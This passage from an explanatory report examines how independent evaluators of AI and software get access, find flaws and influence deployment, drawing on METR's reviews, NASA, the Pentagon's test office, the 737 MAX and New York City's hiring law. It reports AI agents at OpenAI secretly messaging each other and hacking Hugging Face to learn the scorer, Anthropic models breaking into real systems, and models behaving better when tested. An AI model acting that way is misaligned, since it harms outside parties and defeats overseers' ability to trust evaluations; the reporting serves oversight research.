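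Adan and colleagues class only two projects as highly independent, and neither needed much equipment. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that works on speech recognition, used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a charitable grant. A South African team studying how well models recognise sentiment used university hardware and some rented computing. By contrast, a study that used fetal scans from hospitals in five African countries was led from Barcelona, though it ran on a single consumer graphics card. African clinicians were co-authors for collecting the images, but African institutions did not design the study or analyse the results, and more computing power would not have given them those roles.

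Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly circular, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their finding that control of the design alone never produced more than partial independence is more informative. The sample is small and includes only projects with enough public documentation to classify. They also treat a charitable grant as infrastructure that the evaluator controls because the donor cannot withdraw it at will, although a grant runs out just as a company's free credits do.

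To check whether poverty alone explains the problem, Adan and colleagues looked at whether rich countries have it too. They examined three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, by the international network of government AI institutes now called NAAIMES. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. For the July exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published reports credit the lead institute with running them. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. The records do not show whether either country wanted such a role.

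In the July exercise, the automated grader was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people most likely to notice its mistakes had little control over it, though this does not prove that more control would have prevented the mistakes.

The same split could easily arise in a benefits department. DWP might invite a disability charity to write test cases for the advances model and then run them itself. The charity would have real influence over the questions, but it would have to trust DWP about which version of the model answered them, and it could not repeat the test a year later unless DWP agreed.

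### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a non-profit testing organisation, evaluated both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and has described the terms in unusual detail. It acknowledges that these and other companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use.

The most limited form of access was to a document. METR (2026) reviewed a February report from Anthropic on the risk that AI could automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR did not review whether withholding it was appropriate.

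Reviewers need the raw data to confirm that an argument is sound, although they can find flaws without it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as the company claimed, mainly because the models were not capable enough. If Anthropic's staff had misread their monitoring records, the reviewers would probably have missed it.

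Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or vetoed its publication. The company did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the arrangement is less reassuring because a developer could veto unfavorable reviews and let the public see only favorable ones.

METR had far more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March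 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

This access let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public risk report put the acceleration in research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

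METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

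The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's published benchmark analysis gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. A sceptic who prefers 1.4 cannot see the evidence that persuaded METR otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

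In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and many of them went on to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the automated scorer worked than to steal answers.

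OpenAI set the period and the questions. Its own investigation, its planned fixes, and earlier incidents in training were outside the team's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's 37-page account covered what happened before the attack and in the days after it. METR did not see that account before publication and was not asked to check it.

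The length of access also affected the findings. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, to answer questions about the data and to supply a more complete set. The team learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of a project. If the team had been on site for only two days, it might well have published the mistake.

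The inquiry used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Most of the records were too long for people to read, so the team had AI agents do much of the analysis, and warned that the agents were often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model the team used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the two may have shared some blind spots.

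METR could probably have afforded the $400,000 in credits. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the credits were worth less than 1% of that. But even if METR had paid, it would still have depended on OpenAI, which had to grant unusually high limits on how fast the team could use its models and would presumably have objected to METR sending confidential records to a rival's servers. For a smaller evaluator, the bill alone could have ruled out the work.

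METR also says that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates air crashes, by law if companies would not agree.

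### Why developers limit access, and ways to meet their reasons

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. A rival could use details of how a company trains its models, and fraudsters could use details of DWP's models. Access could also let an auditing firm read claimants' bank details, which claimants did not provide for that purpose. Evaluators can also suffer security breaches. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

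Most of these worries concern who holds the information and where, so evaluators can often address them without giving up the test. NIST's method protects trade secrets by accepting only compiled software. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. They point out that companies already let financial auditors and possible buyers inspect their books. But an AI summary would need checking, especially if the developer's own model wrote it.

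Evaluators usually get access to personal data in a secure room. DWP would remove names from a set of past requests and load the requests onto a computer with no internet connection. The evaluator would bring its own code and run it there. Before any table of results left the room, an official would check that nobody could identify a claimant from it.

This protects privacy but places some limits on what the evaluator can report. Such rooms often hide any count below a minimum, say 10, because small numbers can identify people. If the model flagged 40 requests from one small group and staff refused 8 of them, the table would leave the refusal rate blank. The rule therefore hides most about the smallest groups, which may include the people a fairness test is meant to protect. The evaluator could combine several years of data, or the official could let the evaluator say that the gap was large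 without giving the figures.

Redaction also needs rules, since a company can use confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings. A fair procedure would define confidential information in the contract, require the developer to give a reason for each redaction, and let the evaluator tell readers what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR's recent agreements cover much of this, but the developer still makes the final decision about non-public information. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that someone outside management could see whether a redaction was justified.

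A right of access, like the one in the Illinois audit bill, would stop a developer from refusing access, but it would not help an evaluator ask for records that the developer has lost track of. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the missed set only in August, while assembling material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

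## What a separate team finds and what it misses

An evaluator with full access to DWP's advances model would still have to learn things the department's staff already know, such as which kinds of claim look odd but are honest. Premise 3 requires an outsider to have both enough access to a system and enough understanding of it. Insiders usually understand more, but they have more reasons to keep quiet about what they find.

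### A flaw has to be found and then reported

An outside evaluator can find fewer flaws than an insider and still report more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insider finds 80 of every 100 flaws in a system but reports half of those to the official who decides whether to use it, because the rest would embarrass a manager or delay the launch. The official learns of 40. An outsider who knows the system less well finds 45 but reports 95% of them, so the official learns of about 43.

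The outsider could easily lose this lead. An insider who reported 54% of their findings would overtake the outsider, and an outsider with poor data would fall far behind. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditor complete, credible and timely data. If similar obstacles cut the outsider's findings from 45 flaws to 20, the official would hear about only 19.

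Using both evaluators helps a lot if their misses are unrelated. The insider fails to deliver 60% of flaws and the outsider about 57%, so both fail on 0.60 × 0.57, or about 34%, and the official hears about the other 66%. Adding a second insider instead would help much less. Two insiders working separately would find 96 of 100 flaws, but if the same manager blocks half of what they find, only 48 reach the official.

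Evaluators' misses are usually related, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see. Suppose neither evaluator can find 20 of the 100 flaws, the insider finds the other 80, and the outsider finds 45 of those 80. The official then hears about 61 flaws.

| Evaluators (invented numbers) | Flaws found, per 100 | Flaws the official hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | 80 | 40 |
| Outsider | 45 | 43 |
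| Two insiders under one manager | 96 | 48 |
| Insider and outsider, unrelated misses | 89 | 66 |
| Insider and outsider, shared blind spots | 80 | 61 |

An agency could also try to make its insiders more willing to report flaws. If the insider reported 80% of their findings instead of half, the official would hear about 64 flaws without any outsider. Giving insiders a protected way to report to the official might achieve some of that increase for less than the price of an audit.

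The model treats all flaws as equally serious and leaves out false alarms. Someone who misunderstands the data may report flaws that do not exist, which the developer's staff then have to spend time disproving.

### Separate teams at NASA

Nobody knows what percentage of faults a separate team finds in AI systems, but NASA has studied separate teams in ordinary software for decades. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) reports the best-known experiment. Two groups built software from the same requirements, and only one had an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. The researchers recorded when each group found its faults and how long it took to remove them.

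The group with the separate team found errors earlier, needed significantly less time to fix them and produced a substantially more robust program, according to the study's technical report, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998). Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, report that the group found errors a full phase of development earlier, which could mean catching a design mistake before anyone has written code for it. Removing errors took half as much effort.

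Both groups checked their own work, so the experiment compared self-checking alone with self-checking plus a separate IV&V team. But there was only one group of each kind. If the group with the IV&V team also had better programmers, the results would have looked much the same, and no statistical test on the faults could rule that out. The separate team may also have added people, in which case some of the benefit came from more checking rather than from independence. Arthur is also an advocate of independence, and the subtitle of the paper with Nance calls checking without it "a recipe for failure".

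In another NASA trial, the agency's Software Engineering Laboratory used IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar past projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that IV&V improved neither the process nor the product. One possible reason is that the developers had built similar software before and already knew where mistakes were likely, leaving less for a separate team to find. With so few projects, chance could also explain why the two studies differ.

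In 1988, NASA hired a separate contractor to evaluate the Space Shuttle's flight software. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) analyses the 777 issues the contractor had raised by mid-1999. Most were minor, such as typing errors in documents. Of the 164 more serious ones, 80 led to proposed changes in the software, including 13 for possible defects that could have endangered a mission. Another 20 concerned the developer's tests.

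The remaining 64 (39%) needed no change. Some of these still exposed unclear documents, but the figure roughly indicates how often a capable outside team can raise a serious concern about software that turns out to be correct.

Across ten releases, the developer of the main flight system recorded 886 defects before release, while the outside contractor raised 24 serious issues. After release, the developer recorded 209 and the contractor raised 27. These figures are not fully comparable because the developer's count covers only one of the two flight systems and apparently includes minor defects. Still, the contractor seems to have added relatively more once the developer had removed the easier faults.

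Nine errors of the most dangerous kind flew on Shuttle missions before IV&V began, and only one flew afterwards, in code that never ran. But NASA changed much else after the loss of Challenger in 1986, and Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge that other improvements in development may have helped. There had also been more time to find errors in the older software. The comparison therefore probably overstates what the contractor achieved. The 80 changes are stronger evidence.

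The Shuttle arrangement also avoided much of the usual trade-off between independence and knowledge of the system. The contractor had its own budget and reported directly to NASA's managers, but its staff worked in the same place as the developers and talked to them informally. The contractor's staff mostly examined the developer's tests instead of running their own. The contractor stayed from one release to the next, so it could judge a proposed change against problems it had seen before, unlike a consultancy that spends eighty days on a fraud model and then leaves.

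Working through a separate organisation has drawbacks. Easterbrook (1996), in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, found that poor communication and coordination hampered independent verification and validation. An evaluator who gets a design document a month late may report faults in a design that the developers have already abandoned.

### Whether the extra team pays for itself

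IV&V cost the Shuttle programme $3 million to $3.5 million a year in the late 1990s, about 3% of its budget for building and checking software. If the annual cost stayed the same over ten years, each of the 80 proposed changes cost around $400,000. That is cheap if it helps save a spacecraft and its crew, but a benefits department could not afford nearly that much for each fault in a classifier.

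The return on a separate test team depends mainly on how much the faults it catches would otherwise have cost. NASA's *ROI Example* describes a hypothetical release with 100 bugs that cost $1,000 each to fix during testing and $10,000 each once the software is in use. The developer's tests find 75. If the other 25 appear in use, the repair bill is $325,000. If an independent team finds 15 of those 25 during testing, only 10 appear in use and the bill falls to $190,000. The team is worth hiring if it costs less than the $135,000 difference. If a bug in use cost only $2,000 to fix, the difference would shrink to $15,000.

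NASA's estimates of the return on IV&V have varied widely. A 2008 NASA study, cited in a presentation by the company Dulos, found values from 1.5 to 12 and no common method of calculating them. NASA has also claimed benefits of $1.6 billion from $19 million spent on IV&V staff in 2006. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says NASA got the $1.6 billion by multiplying the $19 million by a supposed return of 83 to 1, and argues that the calculation makes no sense.

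An independent team seems to be more useful when it starts early. Arthur and Nance cite one study in which savings equaled 20% to 28% of the cost of independent verification and validation when it began with coding, and 92% to 180% when it began with the requirements. An AI evaluator who arrives just before launch may find that the developer chose a poor definition of fraud a year earlier and built the system around it.

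These calculations leave out costs that fall on claimants, so a benefits department that used the same method would undervalue the evaluator's work.

### When separate teams make the same mistakes

The best evidence on shared blind spots comes from a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

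In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases.

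Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases. Given how often each program failed, unrelated failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so distance did not prevent shared faults either.

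The programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that other problems might give different results. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, but Knight and Leveson said in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these attacks were often inaccurate. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli also questioned the assumption that versions fail independently. They argued that experiments cannot establish this for software that must almost never fail, and that there is no good reason to take it for granted. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points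 out.

Evaluators, like programmers, have to interpret a problem, and they can misinterpret it in the same way. An auditor who adopted DWP's definition of a correct flag, for example, would make the same mistake. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified AI evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of the leading developers. People in the two groups often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways.

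Adding evaluators doesn't help find flaws that none of them can detect. If ten outside evaluators each found 43% of the flaws and their misses were unrelated, together they would find more than 99%. But if all ten are unable to detect the same 20% of the flaws, together they will find at most 80%.

Agreement between evaluators can be misleading, because two teams may produce identical lists of flaws either by finding everything or by looking in the same places. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so we might guess that it found half of all flaws, which would make 60 in total. Together the teams found 50 different flaws, so 10 would remain. But if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and more than 10 remain.

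When outside teams get very different results, as they did for Epic's first sepsis model, comparing their methods can reveal choices that a single evaluator would not think to mention. A second evaluator should therefore preferably have a different background from the first, not just a different employer. For the advances model, a welfare adviser who helps people with rejected claims might notice problems that two statisticians would miss.

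### Problems that distance does not remove

An independent evaluator can carry out the wrong test perfectly. A hiring tool might match recruiters' choices 90% of the time and still be bad at predicting who will do the job well. If the developer measured the match with recruiters' choices, an outside team that repeats the measurement will confirm the 90% and add credibility to a figure that doesn't measure job performance.

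Kalkar and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's skill in applying a method from evidence that the method supports the conclusion. Other fields test their methods separately. US nuclear regulators, for example, expect developers of reactor simulations to compare the predictions with experimental data. An AI evaluator could similarly follow a sample of the people a hiring tool selected and rejected, but could compare their performance only if the rejected applicants found similar jobs elsewhere. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to tell readers when no reliable method exists.

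A good test result in one place can also mislead people elsewhere. Suppose a model catches 60% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In a region where 10% of claims are fraudulent, 57% of its flags are correct. In a region where only 2% are fraudulent, the same error rates mean that just 20% of its flags are correct, so staff would spend most of their time checking honest people.

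Some problems appear only when particular people use a system in their own surroundings. Outside evaluators are especially likely to miss these problems, though a developer in another city may know no more about local conditions than they do. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal for accessibility testing in which disabled people join the teams that try to make AI tools fail, and evaluators also test the tools in homes, workplaces and public spaces. If software engineers test a benefits chatbot in their office and find no problems, a blind claimant may still be unable to use it.

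Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than they do in ordinary use, which can mislead an outside evaluator as easily as it can mislead the developer.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion about an advanced AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Suppose a vendor updates its hiring tool every month and an outside audit takes three months. By the time the report appears, employers are using a version three updates newer than the one the auditor started with. Insiders have an advantage because they hear about each update before it happens.

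Brundage and colleagues would check things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, in periodic deep reviews. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tests would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. For a fraud model, the automated test could be as simple as a weekly count of flags by age group, with an alert to an outside evaluator if the gap between groups exceeded an agreed limit.

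A finding can also stop applying when a system is put to a different use. For example, evidence that a language model drafts good emails does not show that it screens job applicants fairly. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to specify the version, users and permitted uses it covers, and not to apply automatically in another setting. That would prevent a vendor from using one hospital's favourable audit to reassure every other hospital.

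### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Trade groups object that the standards and people needed for good outside audits do not exist yet. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the hiring-software company Workday, opposed California's SB 813 on these grounds in August, calling a state scheme for designating verifiers "premature". The bill did not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience, hold a recognised accreditation or show that anyone had independently validated their methods. The alliance argued that a state designation could lend equal credibility to firms of very different quality.

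In a letter opposing AB 1405, the companion bill that registers auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. A column published by Bramwell (2026), *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, makes the same criticism of Illinois's audit law, saying it describes "a profession that does not exist".

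Many of these groups' members would have to pay for mandatory audits, but people who favour outside evaluation agree with much of the groups' diagnosis. Kalkar and colleagues write that no criteria or institutions currently exist for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators. Effective challenge requires competence as well as independence, and a legal requirement alone cannot create competence.

The usual reply is that demand for audits creates auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of AB 1405, answered an earlier version of the alliance's objection by pointing to New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of automated hiring tools. The committee credits that law with much of the growth in AI auditing firms, naming Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL. It also lists certificates from professional bodies such as the Institute of Internal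 Auditors.

This is some evidence that firms respond to a legal requirement, but the committee does not say when the three firms began, so some may already have been selling similar services. Their existence also does not show that their audits are good, since a law that creates sudden demand for a scarce skill could just as easily attract people who can produce a report quickly and cheaply.

The committee's 2026 analysis more persuasively treats the trade groups' complaint as a reason to set rules on who may audit and how. Auditors are reluctant to train for work that nobody requires, and the resulting shortage of auditors makes legislators reluctant to require it. California legislators removed audit requirements from earlier versions of two AI laws, SB 53 and SB 243, and as of July 2026 the state had never enacted such a requirement, so its auditors have had little guaranteed work to train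 for.

The alliance would prefer companies to write impact assessments and run risk management programmes. These are useful, and an insider's knowledge makes them easier to do well, but they do not avoid the shortage, because somebody still has to test the model and interpret the results. The committee adds in its 2025 analysis that developers' tests of their own systems are just as unregulated as outside audits.

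Both sides argue mostly from examples, but we can roughly estimate how many auditors US agencies would need. The agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI for 2025. If a yearly outside audit of each took 80 working days, the total would be 35,600 days, or about 178 full-time auditors working 200 days a year. A government could probably train a profession that small within a few years, but 178 is more than the 160 federal job advertisements for AI specialists that Brookings counted. Hospitals, banks and employers would need many more auditors for their own systems.

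A gradual start would answer much of the objection. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state approve up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems in a pilot, and Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare. Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving evaluators only for defined kinds of work, so that a firm with experience of classroom tutors could not automatically assess cybersecurity. They also suggest sending evaluators test cases disguised as ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do, to see how well evaluators perform when they do not know they are being checked.

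Such tests could replace the invented 45% with a measured figure. An examiner could plant 20 known faults in a fraud model and its documents and count how many each applicant finds. An applicant who finds 9 would score 45%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the examiner would need several exercises to tell a good evaluator from a lucky one. Giving the same exercise to the developer's own staff would show how much knowledge an agency loses by using outsiders, and how often both groups miss the same faults.

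## Whether findings change what is deployed

Finding a flaw does not help a claimant unless somebody fixes it or stops using the system. In the last section's invented example, using an outsider as well as an insider raised the number of flaws an official hears about from 40 in every 100 to 61. If the official acts on half of the 61, the agency fixes about 30. If the official hears only about the insider's 40 but acts on 80% of them, the agency fixes 32. Premise 4, that the evaluator's findings change the decision, can therefore matter as much as the evaluator's skill or honesty.

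### What an evaluator can make a decision-maker do

Evaluators have very different powers over the official who decides whether to use a system.

| Power | What the decision-maker must do | Example | How the decision-maker can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing | A consultant whose report DWP keeps private | Ignore the advice |
| Have comments recorded | Receive the comments before signing | The reviewer inside a US federal agency | Sign anyway |
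| Publish | Defend the decision to outsiders | The National Audit Office | Wait for attention to fade |
| Delay | Wait until the evaluation is finished | The Pentagon's test office | Use the system widely and call it a trial |
| Veto | Get the evaluator's consent or change the system | An EU notified body, where the AI Act requires one | Argue that the system does not need consent |

An official can ignore an evaluator's recorded comments without immediate consequence, but if the system later fails, investigators can see what the official knew. Publishing the findings lets claimants, journalists and MPs question the decision. Only delaying or vetoing deployment protects people from a faulty system in the meantime.

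Giving an evaluator a veto is not always the best choice. Many of the serious concerns that NASA's outside contractor raised about Shuttle software led to no change, so a contractor with a veto might have held up flights unnecessarily. An evaluator also has a reason to be too strict, because critics blame it much more for approving bad systems than for blocking good ones.

Stronger powers also need clearer standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) notes that assessing a system against a defined standard can lead to compulsory repairs or decide whether a product reaches the market. An opinion about whether a disparity is "proportionate" can't easily carry such consequences, because the developer could fairly ask what it would have to change to pass.

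### The Pentagon's test office

The US armed services test their own weapons, and a separate Pentagon office oversees the tests. Congress created that office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. By law the director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, according to a letter from Democrats in Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Operational tests check whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts to DOT&E.

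The office's main formal power is to delay weapons programs. The services cannot start operational tests of a major weapon until the director approves the plan, and the Pentagon cannot approve full-rate production until the director has reported the results to Congress. After reporting, the director cannot stop production, even if the results are bad.

Even delaying full approval until testing is finished does not always prevent wide deployment. The Pentagon had planned to approve full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in 2019, but the final tests ran late and approval came in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 of the aircraft under what the Pentagon still called low-rate production. A US agency could similarly expand the use of an AI system while still calling it a pilot.

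On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered sharp cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected how quickly the department could deploy the best weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

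GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The Democrats' letter gives the starting figure as 126. Hegseth also ended the office's support from a non-profit research institute that managed its test data. Staff told GAO that they could not access that data for about two months, which hampered their oversight.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Warren lists the Army's new long-range assault aircraft among those removed. GAO found that several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Even with the shorter list, some of the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know.

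The director kept the same legal powers but probably lost influence. The office used to have senior civilians whose rank, in GAO's words, put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, and this affected how seriously the services took it. Influence of this kind is part of effective challenge, and it can be removed without amending a law.

The military services can also avoid the office's oversight. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using the fast track to avoid operational testing. A US agency has a similar incentive to decide that its AI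 is not high-impact.

By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office itself pulled them. The law still requires a version for Congress that can be shared without restrictions, but journalists and outside experts lost an easy way to check which weapons had failed their tests.

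In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials took a more moderate view of the cuts, saying that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. This is plausible, since the services still run the tests. GAO warns that more weapons may reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Nobody has publicly tied a particular faulty weapon to the cuts, but such a link will be harder to find with fewer people documenting faults.

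Congress responded by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In their letter, the Democrats say the department is not meeting this requirement. The director still reported to Congress, but the secretary, whose department buys the weapons, could decide how many people remained to evaluate them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can veto new airliners, because US airlines cannot carry passengers in a type it has not certified. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees approved much of the design as the FAA's representatives. They knew the aircraft better than the FAA did, but Boeing paid their salaries.

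Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from a single sensor.

A US House committee found that important information about Boeing's MCAS software had not reached the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result but did not report it to the agency. Boeing later increased the maximum amount MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing had checked it properly.

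The House committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who represented the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures suggest that many of the people who held the FAA's authority did not feel free to use it, though they do not show that pressure caused any particular omission.

The FAA did not ground the aircraft on the basis of its own findings either. In December 2018, after the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already warned pilots and told them how to respond, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

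A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary judged the FAA's system of delegation effective overall, and US airlines had an excellent safety record under it. The FAA could hardly employ enough engineers to check every part itself. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it, and strengthened the rules against interfering with their work.

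An AI regulator that lets developers do its testing would face the same difficulty, because it could have the power to block a launch but never learn of a reason to.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

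The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" who had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor can take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

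For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The result is called an impact ratio and is similar to DWP's fairness ratios. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

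For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audits and notices, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight does not need an audit, and outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs them.

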